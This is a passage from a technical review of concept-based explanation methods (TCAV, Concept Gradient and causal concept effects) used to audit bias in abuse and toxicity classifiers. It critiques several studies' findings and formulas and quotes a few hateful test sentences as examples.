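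A likelier explanation is that averaging unrelated tweets leaves mostly the component that all tweets share. This is inferred from the formulas and is not a finding of any of these papers. If moving along this component lowers the logit for "abusive", every such average scores 0. A separator between two random sets largely cancels the shared component and leaves an arbitrary direction, so its score is near 0 on some runs and near 1 on others. This fits the large standard deviation, since the maximum for scores between 0 and 1 is 0.5. It doesn't explain why two classifiers averaged 0.7 instead of 0.5. Repeated samples from the same two pools of tweets may reflect a chance difference between the pools.

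Two other papers give some independent evidence for a shared component. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports that the representations in language models are typically offset from zero in a consistent direction. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the mean over 100 baseline words because the shared part otherwise dominates comparisons between concepts. Neither paper examined these abuse detectors. Anyone with access to the models could test the explanation directly by checking whether the derivative along the mean of the random tweets is negative.

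If the explanation is right, the scores of zero in the 2022 papers are weak evidence that a concept has no influence. As in the small case, a concept could raise the logit relative to ordinary text but not by enough to outweigh the shared component's negative effect. High scores would still be reliable evidence of influence, because a concept can overcome that negative effect only if its own effect is positive.

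In the sentiment study, Nejadgholi and colleagues appended short sentences to random tweets and measured how much the probability of "toxic" rose. Moderately negative sentences raised it by 0.12, and a mixture of very negative and very positive ones raised it by 0.11. The TCAV scores were 0.47 for the moderately negative sentences and 0.01 for the mixture. They conclude that TCAV, unlike the rise in probability, distinguishes coherent concepts from incoherent ones. But the second reading could also explain the mixture's low score, because averaging opposite sentiments cancels part of the shift towards "toxic", and the remaining shift could be too small to outweigh the offset.

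The difference of means avoids the offset and keeps the stability of averaging. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes it as the most widely used way to build the vectors that steer language models. On Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity, Aslam and colleagues found that TCAV scores from such vectors had an average standard deviation of 0.000 across runs, compared with 0.162 for support vector machines. This stability does not guarantee that the direction is right. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, scores from trained separators agreed better across layers than scores from the difference of means, and they suspect that the difference of means gave the worse vector.

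### Collected texts or filled templates

The measured sensitivity depends on the examples as well as the formula. To study anti-Asian abuse during the COVID-19 pandemic, Nejadgholi and colleagues used real tweets, which let them define implicit abuse as a concept. One example is "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus", which contains no insult that a word list would catch. But real tweets on one concept usually share other properties, such as topic, period or writing style, and the vector reflects these too. Someone also has to find and label the tweets.

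The sentiment study filled the template "They are ___." with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The adjectives came from an existing lexicon with sentiment ratings, so nobody had to label the sentences for toxicity. Labeling them would have been impossible anyway, because "They are terrible" may refer to immigrants or to computers. The template keeps almost everything except sentiment constant, but the result covers only one of the many grammatical constructions people use to express sentiment.

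Templates also cause a problem when the comparison texts are ordinary tweets. A separator trained to distinguish sentences like "Muslims are disgusting" from random tweets can succeed by detecting short sentences of the form "X are Y". The 2023 study compared templated sentences with random tweets, so part of the difference between its concepts and the random ones may come from sentence form. The sentiment study had a better control, since it put neutral and positive adjectives into the same template. Those concepts scored 0 for every label, which makes it unlikely that the template alone produced the high scores for negative adjectives.

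Kim and colleagues had already proposed a more direct solution, the relative CAV, which separates examples of one concept from examples of a contrasting concept rather than from random examples. An auditor could contrast negative with neutral adjectives in the same template, or biographies of women with biographies of men in the same occupation. Anything the two sets share, including the template, then largely cancels out. The resulting score has a narrower meaning because it depends on the chosen alternative.

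### Concepts that are not a single direction

All of these vectors are based on the assumption that a concept corresponds to one direction in the representation space. Suppose instead that the first number in a representation, $r_1$, runs from −2 for very negative texts to +2 for very positive ones. The concept is "emotional language" of either kind, measured by $r_1^2$, and the logit also equals $r_1^2$, so the classifier relies entirely on this concept. Emotional and neutral texts then have the same mean, so the difference of means is zero. A vector along $r_1$ doesn't help either, because the logit's derivative in that direction is $2r_1$, which is positive for half the texts and negative for the other half. The score is therefore 0.5, which would normally mean that the concept has no consistent influence.

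Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the fixed vector with a function $c(r)$ that measures how strongly the concept is present and may be non-linear. Their score compares the gradients of the two functions at each text:

$$\text{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla c(r) \cdot \nabla h(r)}{\lVert \nabla c(r) \rVert^2}$$

The result is how much the logit changes per unit of change in the concept when the representation moves in the direction that changes the concept fastest. In the example, both gradients are $2r_1$, so the score is $4r_1^2 / 4r_1^2 = 1$ for every text with any emotion in it, which is correct. If the concept is linear, $c(r) = v_C \cdot r$, the score is the ordinary derivative multiplied by a positive scaling factor, so the two always have the same sign.

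Bai and colleagues obtain $c$ by fine-tuning a copy of the original classifier to predict the concept. On an artificial task with a known answer, the squared error of Concept Gradient was 0.0036, against 0.035 for the best CAV. They also ranked 112 attributes, such as bill shape, for pictures of birds. With one network, Concept Gradient's top 30 included 98% of the attributes present in a picture, compared with 73% for TCAV. But a method can score well on this test by finding attributes that are in the picture, whether or not the classifier relied on them. The fine-tuned copy may also recognise the concept from information that the original classifier ignores. Neither experiment used text, so they don't show how well the method works on it.

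Bai and colleagues also show that the result depends on whether overlapping concepts are measured separately or together. In their example, the output is $r_1 + r_2$, concept A is $r_1$, and concept B is $r_1 + 0.1 r_2$. Measured separately, A scores 1 and B scores about 1.09. Measured together, A scores −9 and B scores 10, because raising A by 1 while keeping B constant requires lowering $r_2$ by 10. On the bird pictures, separate scores agreed far better with the attributes that people labeled. The choice is less clear for bias, because gender overlaps with many concepts in a biography, including occupation, and a separate score for gender includes influence that comes through all of them.

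### Can these methods recognise a protected attribute?

A derivative along a "gender" vector is informative only if the vector tracks gender, including in texts from other sources. *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, ESANN 2025) tested this for gender, race, religion and disability. It compared three methods on representations from pretrained language models without fine-tuning, including a CAV from a trained separator and a concept bottleneck model, which is a classifier that computes scores for named concepts and uses them in its prediction. The version of the bottleneck model in this paper also had a set of unnamed scores.

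The third method, a bias subspace, needs no labeled texts. The researcher lists a few terms for each group and averages their representations into a group mean $\hat e_i$. Each group's direction is the difference between its own mean and the average of all $n$ group means:

$$a_i = \hat e_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat e_j$$

This is again a difference of means, with the other groups in place of random texts.

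Schröder and colleagues used Bias in Bios, Civil Comments, CrowS-Pairs (a collection of stereotypical sentences) and TwitterAAE (tweets labeled as African American or white English). They measured the two trained methods by F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found and has a maximum of 1. The transferred results are averages over vectors or bottlenecks trained on a different dataset.

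| Test data | CAV, same dataset | CAV, transferred | Bottleneck, same dataset | Bottleneck, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Civil Comments | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs | – | 0.37 | – | 0.45 |
| TwitterAAE | – | 0.08 | – | 0.005 |

The biographies are an easy case, since each has one gender label and usually contains many gendered words. Even there, the CAV lost half its score when it came from another dataset. Most texts in Civil Comments mention no group, and both methods did poorly on that dataset even without transfer. The results for TwitterAAE were near zero because the vectors came from texts that mention race, while the tweets are labeled by their author's dialect. An auditor who defines "race" by mentions and finds no sensitivity has therefore learned very little about how the classifier treats Black authors.

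Schröder and colleagues compared all three methods by correlation with the true labels, because a bias subspace has no natural threshold for deciding whether a group is present. The trained methods were slightly ahead overall, and all the methods did better on gender and religion than on race and disability. The trained methods worked best for the groups that appeared most often in their training data. Bias subspaces gave better estimates for marginalized groups than for the majority group, but worked poorly on texts that mention both men and women, because the directions for the two are opposite. Averaging over all the tokens of a text also worked better than the single-token representation used in the studies of abuse detectors, although those classifiers were fine-tuned and may differ in this respect. Schröder and colleagues found none of the methods convincing without further work, so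 an auditor should check a vector on labeled texts from the intended setting, separately for each group, before interpreting its TCAV score.

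## What biases have concept tests found in abuse detectors?

Isar Nejadgholi and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada began concept testing of abuse detectors with three studies from 2022 and 2023. They tested only fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a small model by current standards.

### Abuse that older classifiers missed

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, existing abuse detectors had not been trained on words such as "wuhanvirus". To find out what such detectors would miss, Nejadgholi and colleagues trained one classifier on Wikipedia comments and another on the Founta tweets, all written before the pandemic. They tested both on two collections of tweets about COVID-19, COVID-HATE and East-Asian Prejudice. They called abuse explicit if its insults or rudeness were recognisable without knowledge of the pandemic. By this standard, 85% of the abusive tweets in COVID-HATE were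 explicit, but only 8% of those they checked in East-Asian Prejudice.

The Wikipedia classifier detected 78% of the abusive tweets in COVID-HATE and 21% of those in East-Asian Prejudice. The Founta classifier detected 73% and 23%. Discovering this kind of weakness takes a large labeled test set, which nobody has when a new form of abuse appears. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore tried to find such weaknesses with TCAV. The table shows the average TCAV scores for the label "abusive", including those of a classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice.

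| Training data | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit, from East-Asian Prejudice | Implicit, from COVID-HATE | General hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

A concept made of harmless tweets about COVID-19 scored 0.00 for every classifier, so the topic does not explain the high scores. The zeros for implicit abuse are weaker evidence, since the shared component of averaged vectors may have lowered them, but the low detection rates also suggest that the classifiers recognize implicit abuse poorly.

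Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the two general classifiers are sensitive only to explicit anti-Asian abuse. That is too strong, because the implicit examples from COVID-HATE have a score of 0.32, which is far enough from zero to pass the t-test they describe with 1,000 vectors per concept. The result for implicit abuse evidently depends on the source of the examples.

The study also did not compare implicit abuse of Asian people with implicit abuse of other groups, so it can't show that the classifiers protect Asian people less than others. It found that the classifiers overlook implicit abuse, which was a serious problem for Asian people in 2020.

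### The degree of explicitness

To repair the classifier, somebody has to choose which new tweets to label and add to the training data. Nejadgholi and colleagues reasoned that implicit abuse would teach it the most, and they devised a score to find such tweets. The degree of explicitness of a new tweet starts from the average of its representation and those of two randomly chosen examples of explicit abuse:

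$$v_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(r_1 + r_2 + r_{\text{new}})$$

The method computes the TCAV score of this vector, repeats the procedure with many random pairs, and averages the scores. Adding another explicit tweet leaves the average close to 1, while adding an implicit one lowers it.

They then ranked the 16,000 training tweets in East-Asian Prejudice by this score and added the lowest-scoring ones to the Wikipedia training data. For comparison, they also tried the conventional choice, adding the tweets about which the classifier was least confident. They measured the results by F1 score and AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random abusive text above a random harmless one.

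| Tweets added | AUC, new tweets | F1, new tweets | F1, old Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 least explicit | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 least confident | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Retraining on the less explicit tweets gave the best results on the new tweets and did not worsen results on the old comments. The retrained classifier found many more abusive tweets than the one retrained on low-confidence tweets, with slightly more false alarms. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Nejadgholi and colleagues used the test set to choose the best number of tweets for each method. They also did not try a random sample of 3,000 tweets. With 5,000 added tweets, the two methods performed about equally.

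It is not obvious that the score measures explicitness. Suppose the final layer is linear, with weights $w$ and constant $b$, so that the classifier's logit for the new tweet is $h_{\text{new}} = w \cdot r_{\text{new}} + b$. The derivative along the new vector is then

$$w \cdot v_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(w \cdot r_1 + w \cdot r_2 + h_{\text{new}} - b)$$

Only the logit for "abusive" depends on the new tweet, so the degree of explicitness would rank tweets approximately as the classifier's own score does. Apart from ties, the rankings would match exactly without the tanh layer in RoBERTa's standard classification head.

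This follows from the formula, not from the study's results, but it fits what Nejadgholi and colleagues observed. The classifier tended to get low-scoring tweets right if they were harmless and wrong if they were abusive, as one would expect if a low score means the classifier predicts that a tweet is harmless. The formula also explains why the new score separated explicit from implicit abuse and confidence did not, since a classifier can be equally confident that an explicit tweet is abusive and that an implicit one is harmless. Adding the tweets with the lowest abuse scores might have worked just as well, without any concept vectors.

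Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (2024), in *KTCR*, used the same score to select tweets and added a training step that makes the classifier more sensitive to a vector for implicit hate. One version reached an AUC of 0.91 on East-Asian Prejudice but got worse on the Wikipedia comments, where its F1 score was 0.76, compared with 0.82 for the 2022 classifier. The figures they give for the original method are identical to those from 2022, so this isn't an independent replication. They also couldn't obtain the same version of COVID-HATE.

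### Praise that counts as toxic

The second study tested whether a classifier uses sentiment in the same way for every social group. Nejadgholi and colleagues chose a public model trained on Civil Comments to predict both whether a comment is toxic and which groups it mentions. Its developers had already tried to make it fairer by optimising a measure that combines overall AUC with AUCs for comments about particular groups, which is a form of outcome fairness.

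In the template "They are ___.", very negative adjectives scored 0.87 for the label "toxicity" and negative ones 0.47, while neutral and positive ones scored 0. Profane words, used as a control, scored 0.88.

Nejadgholi and colleagues then replaced "They" with the seven groups from HateCheck, with "These people" as a baseline, and with "These things" as a further control. "These things" scored 0 for toxicity at every level.

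| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
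| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even positive sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, such as "Black people are wonderful", push the classifier towards "toxic", while negative sentences about disabled people barely do. The classifier also predicts types of toxicity, and some of those results look like stereotypes. Only sentences about gay people raise the score for "sexually explicit", and they do so at every level of sentiment. The label "threat" responds appreciably only to sentences about Muslims, with a score of 0.20 even for neutral adjectives.

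These scores also come from averaged vectors, so the low scores for disabled people would mean little by themselves. But the sentences about "These people" and "Disabled people" use the same template and adjectives, so their shared wording can't explain why the negative versions score 0.83 and 0.01, respectively.

A concept with a TCAV score of 0.92 may still have a very small effect on each text, so the score does not mean that the classifier flags 92% of compliments to Black people. Nejadgholi and colleagues measured how much the probability rose only for the "They are" sentences, where very negative adjectives raised the probability by 0.22 on average.

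They interpret the results as a failure of procedural fairness, since the classifier's use of sentiment seems to depend on the group. But the scores are also compatible with a classifier that gives sentiment the same weight for every group. Suppose sentiment contributes between +2 (very negative) and −2 (very positive) to the derivative. If "These people" adds nothing, the total falls from +2 to −2, and the TCAV score falls from 1 to 0. If "Gay people" adds 3, the total falls from +5 to +1, and the score stays at 1. Sentiment has the same weight in both cases, and the scores differ because "Gay people" adds a fixed penalty. Testing a vector that contrasts positive with negative sentences about the same group could distinguish between these explanations.

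Under either explanation, the identity term outweighs the praise. The developers had optimised for outcomes, but this had not removed the dependence on identity terms. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest adding positive comments about gay people, Black people and Muslims to the training data, along with very negative comments about disabled people, but they did not test this.

### When a concept is enough for the label

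A good abuse detector should treat negative emotion as a warning sign but still consider the context. Otherwise it will flag people who describe or condemn the abuse of their own group. The third study, by Nejadgholi and colleagues in 2023, tested whether classifiers had instead learned to treat negative emotion as globally sufficient, meaning that its presence alone produces the label "abusive".

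They compared three public classifiers, named after their training data. Civil is the same model as in the sentiment study. Jigsaw was trained on Civil Comments and Wikipedia comments, and TweetEval on about 12,000 tweets labeled for offensive language. The challenge set consisted of 280 sentences from HateCheck, all containing a very negative description of a protected group. Half are hateful, and half condemn such hate, as in "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting."

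Accuracy on this set depends on the threshold above which a text counts as abusive, and different users need different thresholds. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1 and measured false sufficiency as 1 minus the area under the curve.

A classifier that gives all 280 sentences a probability of 0.9 shows why 0.5 means no separation. At any threshold below 0.9, it flags everything and is right about the hateful half. At any higher threshold, it flags nothing and is right about the other half. Accuracy is 50% at every threshold, so the area is 0.5. In general, let $p_a$ be the probability that the classifier gives to an abusive sentence and $p_h$ the probability that it gives to a harmless one. With two halves of equal size, accuracy at threshold $t$ is

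$$A(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} P(p_a > t) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(p_h \le t)$$

The share of texts above a threshold, added up over all thresholds, is their average probability. The measure therefore simplifies to

$$\text{False sufficiency} = 1 - \int_0^1 A(t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\bar p_a - \bar p_h)$$

The measure depends only on the gap between the two average probabilities. Civil scored 0.41 (a gap of 0.18), Jigsaw 0.40 (a gap of 0.20) and TweetEval 0.50 (no gap). TweetEval therefore gave sentences that condemn hate the same average probability of being abusive as hateful sentences. The other two did only slightly better, and at most thresholds all three flagged the majority of both kinds of sentence.

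The simplified formula also shows two weaknesses in the measure. A classifier that gives every abusive sentence a probability of 0.97 and every harmless one 0.93 separates them perfectly at a threshold of 0.95, yet its false sufficiency is 0.48. A classifier that gives every sentence 0.02 has a false sufficiency of 0.50, although the concept never triggers the label. Interpreting the measure therefore requires looking at the probabilities too.

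### Where the two measures disagree

Nejadgholi and colleagues tested whether TCAV could replace challenge sets, which take effort to write. They filled the template "[GROUP] are ___." with 368 words for disgust and anger and calculated the TCAV magnitude score, which reflects how strongly a concept raises the logit. They then repeated both tests for four separate emotions. The challenge set used groups such as doctors and teachers, and TCAV used the template "They are ___." Each cell in the table below gives false sufficiency first and TCAV magnitude second.

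| Classifier | Protected groups | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.41 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.50 / 0.15 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.13 |

TweetEval scores worst on both measures in every column, and Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the two measures give similar insights. But the other results mostly differ between the measures. For all four emotions, Civil has higher false sufficiency than Jigsaw but a lower magnitude. Which emotion scores worst also depends on the measure. For Jigsaw, disgust has the highest magnitude but the lowest false sufficiency.

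One reason may be that the emotion challenge sets use different emotion words in their abusive and harmless halves. In the anger set, for example, an abusive sentence calls a group "abhorrent", while a harmless one describes people as "infuriated by the injustice". A classifier can separate these by the emotion word alone, so a low false sufficiency doesn't prove that it considers context. The HateCheck sentences are a better test of this because words like "disgusting" occur in both halves.

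For protected groups, the comparison with random concepts is also unclear. Jigsaw's magnitude of 0.04 is no higher than the 0.05 for random concepts in the same classifier. Nejadgholi and colleagues first write that Civil's magnitude is significantly above random, but then write that only TweetEval's is. They conclude that the best classifiers do not over-rely on negative emotion. This is hard to reconcile with the challenge set, where Jigsaw, the best of the three, had a gap of only 0.20 between hate and condemnation of hate.

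The magnitude score picked out one clearly bad classifier from three. This is useful for someone choosing between models without a challenge set, but it isn't enough evidence to rank classifiers that are close together. Nejadgholi and colleagues also recommend the scores only for concepts already known to matter.

### One template and a few public models

The sentiment study also used the Civil model, so each paper's results are an unplanned check on the other's. In 2022, very negative adjectives in the template "They are ___." scored 0.87 for toxicity. In 2023, the direction scores in the same template were 0.48 for disgust words and 0.26 for anger words, and Nejadgholi and colleagues concluded that the classifier was not significantly sensitive to negative emotion.

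The word lists differ, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap for disgust. The method also changed, from averaged vectors to separators trained against random tweets. The 2022 conclusion is more credible because the 0.22 rise in the probability of "toxic" was measured directly on the model's output. So a finding of no sensitivity can depend on how the auditor builds the vector.

Measured bias can also depend on how the test sentences are worded. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded five templates from an established toxicity test in 43 ways that kept the meaning roughly the same. For example, "[NAME] is a/an [ADJ] [IDENTITY]" became "[NAME] can be described as a/an [ADJ] [IDENTITY]". They ran all versions through a RoBERTa classifier and added up how far the error rate for each identity term was from the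 overall rate. With the new wordings, this measure of bias fell by 25% for false alarms and rose by 127% for missed toxicity.

Seshadri and colleagues tested outputs rather than concept vectors, but a vector built from a single template has the same problem. The sentiment study shows that one classifier reacts badly to "Gay people are" followed by an adjective. It doesn't show whether the classifier reacts the same way to "my gay neighbour helped me move", and a good result on one template would be even weaker evidence. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the method can't assess how a classifier treats texts written by members of a group.

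The similarity of the models also limits the conclusions. All the classifiers in the three studies build on the same pretrained model, and Civil and Jigsaw aren't independent examples because they share much of their training data. The studies show that these biases can occur, even in a classifier optimised for fairness, but not how common they are.

### Later work on toxicity

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, replaced the fixed vectors with Concept Gradient, which allows for non-linear concepts. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on 36,000 comments from Civil Comments and used the dataset's labels for types of toxicity, such as "insult", "threat" and "obscene", as concepts. The two methods mostly gave the same direction for a concept's influence. But on harmless comments that the classifier had wrongly flagged as toxic, the concept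 vectors gave positive scores to "obscene" and "sexually explicit", while Concept Gradient gave negative ones.

The paper treats the positive scores as errors caused by the assumption of linearity. But the correct scores for these comments are unknown, and obscenity could plausibly have pushed the comments towards "toxic". It is also unclear what the reported averages represent, because many are negative even though the stated formula averages absolute values, which can't be negative.

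The same study tried to find the words behind the classifier's 232 errors. A language model picked out words from each misclassified comment that might have caused the error, then sorted the resulting 786 words into groups. The language model had no access to the classifier, so its choices are only plausible guesses. The study then measured how strongly each concept influenced the classification of comments containing these words. It included comments that the classifier got right, so a high score doesn't link a word to errors either.

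Finally, Garg, Singh and colleagues tested a fix on a smaller classifier, trained on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments. To make the classifier rely less on one group of suspect words, they added 1,000 generated toxic sentences that contained none of them. On 200 new comments, its F1 score fell from 90.98% to 87.99%. They report that the additions reduced misclassifications, but their table shows a rise from 18 to 24. All of the increase came from harmless comments flagged as toxic.

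This result isn't surprising, because the new sentences gave the classifier examples of toxic texts without the suspect words but no harmless texts with them. They also raised the toxic share of the training data from 50% to 60%. The obvious alternative is to add harmless comments that contain the words. The paper rejects this on the grounds that such words are inherently toxic, but it also quotes a harmless comment that begins "Damn it feels great".

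Tests of outputs suggest that only some of the older findings carry over to other systems. In classifiers trained on Civil Comments, *UNMASK* (2026) still found large effects of terms for race and sexual orientation. *Lost in Moderation* found that commercial services mostly give higher hate scores to terms for minorities than to terms for majorities, especially in harmless text. Amazon Comprehend had the strongest such bias, against Muslims and Jews, but this bias disappeared on hateful text. The biases linked to Black people were comparatively small, unlike in the sentiment study.

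Newer classifiers based on large language models seem to have a different problem. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of them on 421 HateCheck templates, each filled with the same seven groups. For each template, it compared one group's errors with the average for the other six. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points.

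One of the missed sentences was "I really can't stand women like you." Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not eliminate the gap. But the differences in false alarms largely disappeared when every group appeared in the same sentences. Wang and Song traced most of the apparent differences to reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups.

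## Does the concept itself change the prediction?

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a score of 0.9 to every text that contains profanity and 0.1 to every other text, and ignores which social groups a text mentions. An auditor runs it on a collection in which 80% of the texts that mention a certain group contain profanity, compared with 20% of the other texts. The average scores for the two kinds of text are

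$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

The gap of 0.48 is due to confounding, although it looks like a severe bias against the group. Profanity affects the score and is more common in texts about the group. Adding or removing a mention of the group would not change the score of any text, so the causal effect of the mention is zero.

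Concept vectors can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the first number in a representation is 1 if the text mentions the group and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it contains profanity and 0 otherwise. If 80% of texts about the group contain profanity and 20% of other texts do, the two sets average (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), so the difference of means is (1, 0.6). The classifier's score rises only with the second number, but the derivative along this vector is positive for every text, which gives a TCAV score of 1. The studies of abuse detectors reduced this problem by putting different groups into the same template. With texts from real forums, an auditor needs another way to separate the concept from whatever tends to appear with it.

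### The causal concept effect

Research on image classifiers introduced a measure called the causal concept effect, which Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, applied to text. It is the average change in a model's output when a concept is set to one value rather than another:

$$\text{CaCE}(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C=c')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C=c)\big]$$

Here $f(X)$ is the classifier's output for a text $X$, $C$ is the concept, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts. The notation $do(C=c')$ means an intervention that sets the concept to $c'$ in every text, instead of selecting the texts that already have this value. If half the texts in the example mention the group, then half of all texts contain profanity. Adding the mention to every text or removing it from every text doesn't change which texts contain profanity, so the average score is 0.5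 in both cases.

The individual causal concept effect is the same comparison for a single text $x$:

$$\text{ICaCE}(x, c \to c') = f(\tilde x_{C=c'}) - f(x)$$

The counterfactual text $\tilde x_{C=c'}$ is what $x$ would have been if the concept had the value $c'$. For example, if a screening model scores a man's CV at 0.62 and would score it at 0.55 if the applicant were a woman, the individual effect is −0.07. Individual effects can be large even when their average is zero, as when a concept raises half the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2.

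Anyone with access to the classifier can run it again, but the counterfactual text, meaning the same text with the concept changed, usually doesn't exist. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes this as the fundamental problem of causal inference, which remains even though every number inside a neural network is visible. Researchers either write the missing text or try to change the classifier's representation of the original text to what the missing text would have produced.

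### Direct and total effects

A counterfactual text should keep everything else constant, but it isn't always clear what that includes. In the opening example, hostile forums might attract both profanity and talk about the group. Adding or removing a mention of the group then doesn't change the profanity, and the effect on the prediction is zero. But if mentioning the group provokes writers to swear, changing the mention also changes the profanity. The total effect is then 0.48, while the direct effect, with profanity held constant, is still zero. The texts look identical in both cases, so an auditor has to make an assumption about how they came about. Researchers usually draw this assumption as a causal graph, a diagram of which properties influence which.

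*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds in which the causal graph is known. In one, a nurse's risk of workplace violence depends on gender, race, department and other properties. Leaving out random noise and rounding to whole numbers, being a man adds 0.5 to the risk score directly. It also adds 0.25 by making a riskier department more likely and subtracts about 0.1 through licence type and seniority, for a total effect of about 0.65. Race is coded as a number from 0 to 3, and each step subtracts 0.2 directly and adds 0.2 through the department. These two effects cancel, leaving a total of about −0.1 per step through licence type and seniority.

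Both effects matter for bias. If women in a set of CVs have less work experience, the total effect of gender on a screening score includes the penalty for less experience. The direct effect includes only the difference gender makes to the scores of equally experienced applicants. Procedural fairness, as defined earlier, mostly concerns the direct effect, while gaps in outcomes are closer to the total effect.

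Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, use the same split to measure how much of a model's output each concept causes. They argue that the link between concepts and outputs in concept-based explanations is typically just a correlation. For example, a bird classifier might activate "has red plumage" for every cardinal even though the crest drives its prediction. They train an extra layer so that the active concepts are the ones that cause the output, but they tested it on aircraft control, driving and pictures of birds, not on text.

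### Human-written counterfactuals

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to change one aspect of each (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping the rest. An edit could make the aspect positive or negative, or remove it from the review. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" could become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This produced 15,089 texts in total, and five people rated each one from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most raters agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

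Researchers can use the dataset to compare an aspect's effect on human ratings with its effect on a classifier's predictions. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for the human raters and for a BERT classifier trained to predict their ratings.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
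| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of numbers well aligned. The numbers do align for food and noise, but the classifier gives service about 45% more weight than the raters do. An excess this large would be a serious finding if the concept were an applicant's gender.

Abraham and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could predict the individual effects without seeing the counterfactual texts. The six methods included TCAV, CausaLM and iterative nullspace projection, which deletes a concept from the representation. The baseline was simple matching. To estimate how bad food would change a review's score, it finds a different review with bad food and the same service, ambiance and noise, and subtracts one output from the other. A separate classifier predicts the aspects, so matching doesn't need human labels at this stage.

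This baseline was the best method overall. Nullspace projection tied with it on the direction of the effects, and a method that fits a simple regression to the concepts did as well as any other on at least one measure. The rest did worse. But the comparison was uneven, because matching uses the predicted aspects and the intended change, while TCAV uses neither. For a review with bad food, TCAV gives the same estimate whether the food becomes good, which raises BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars, or disappears from the review, which raises it by 1.00. CausaLM and nullspace projection can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. Their results on CEBaB are evidence that they don't predict the effects of specific changes well, but they weren't designed to do so.

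### Counterfactuals written by a language model

Human edits are expensive, so *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to edit the texts instead. The prompt names the concept to change and the confounding concepts to keep. The classifier then scores the original and the edited text, and the difference is the concept's estimated effect. This works for any classifier that returns scores, even if its representations are unavailable. To reduce language model use, the paper also proposes a version that needs one only during training, to learn a representation in which the nearest text with the desired concept value is a good substitute for an edited text.

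On CEBaB, the model-written counterfactuals gave better explanations than matching. But the reference texts in CEBaB are edits by people told to change one aspect of a short review. Toker and colleagues argue that a language model scores better on this test by imitating human editors, and that the test does not show whether the edited text is what would have existed if the concept had been different.

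### Counterfactuals from a simulated world

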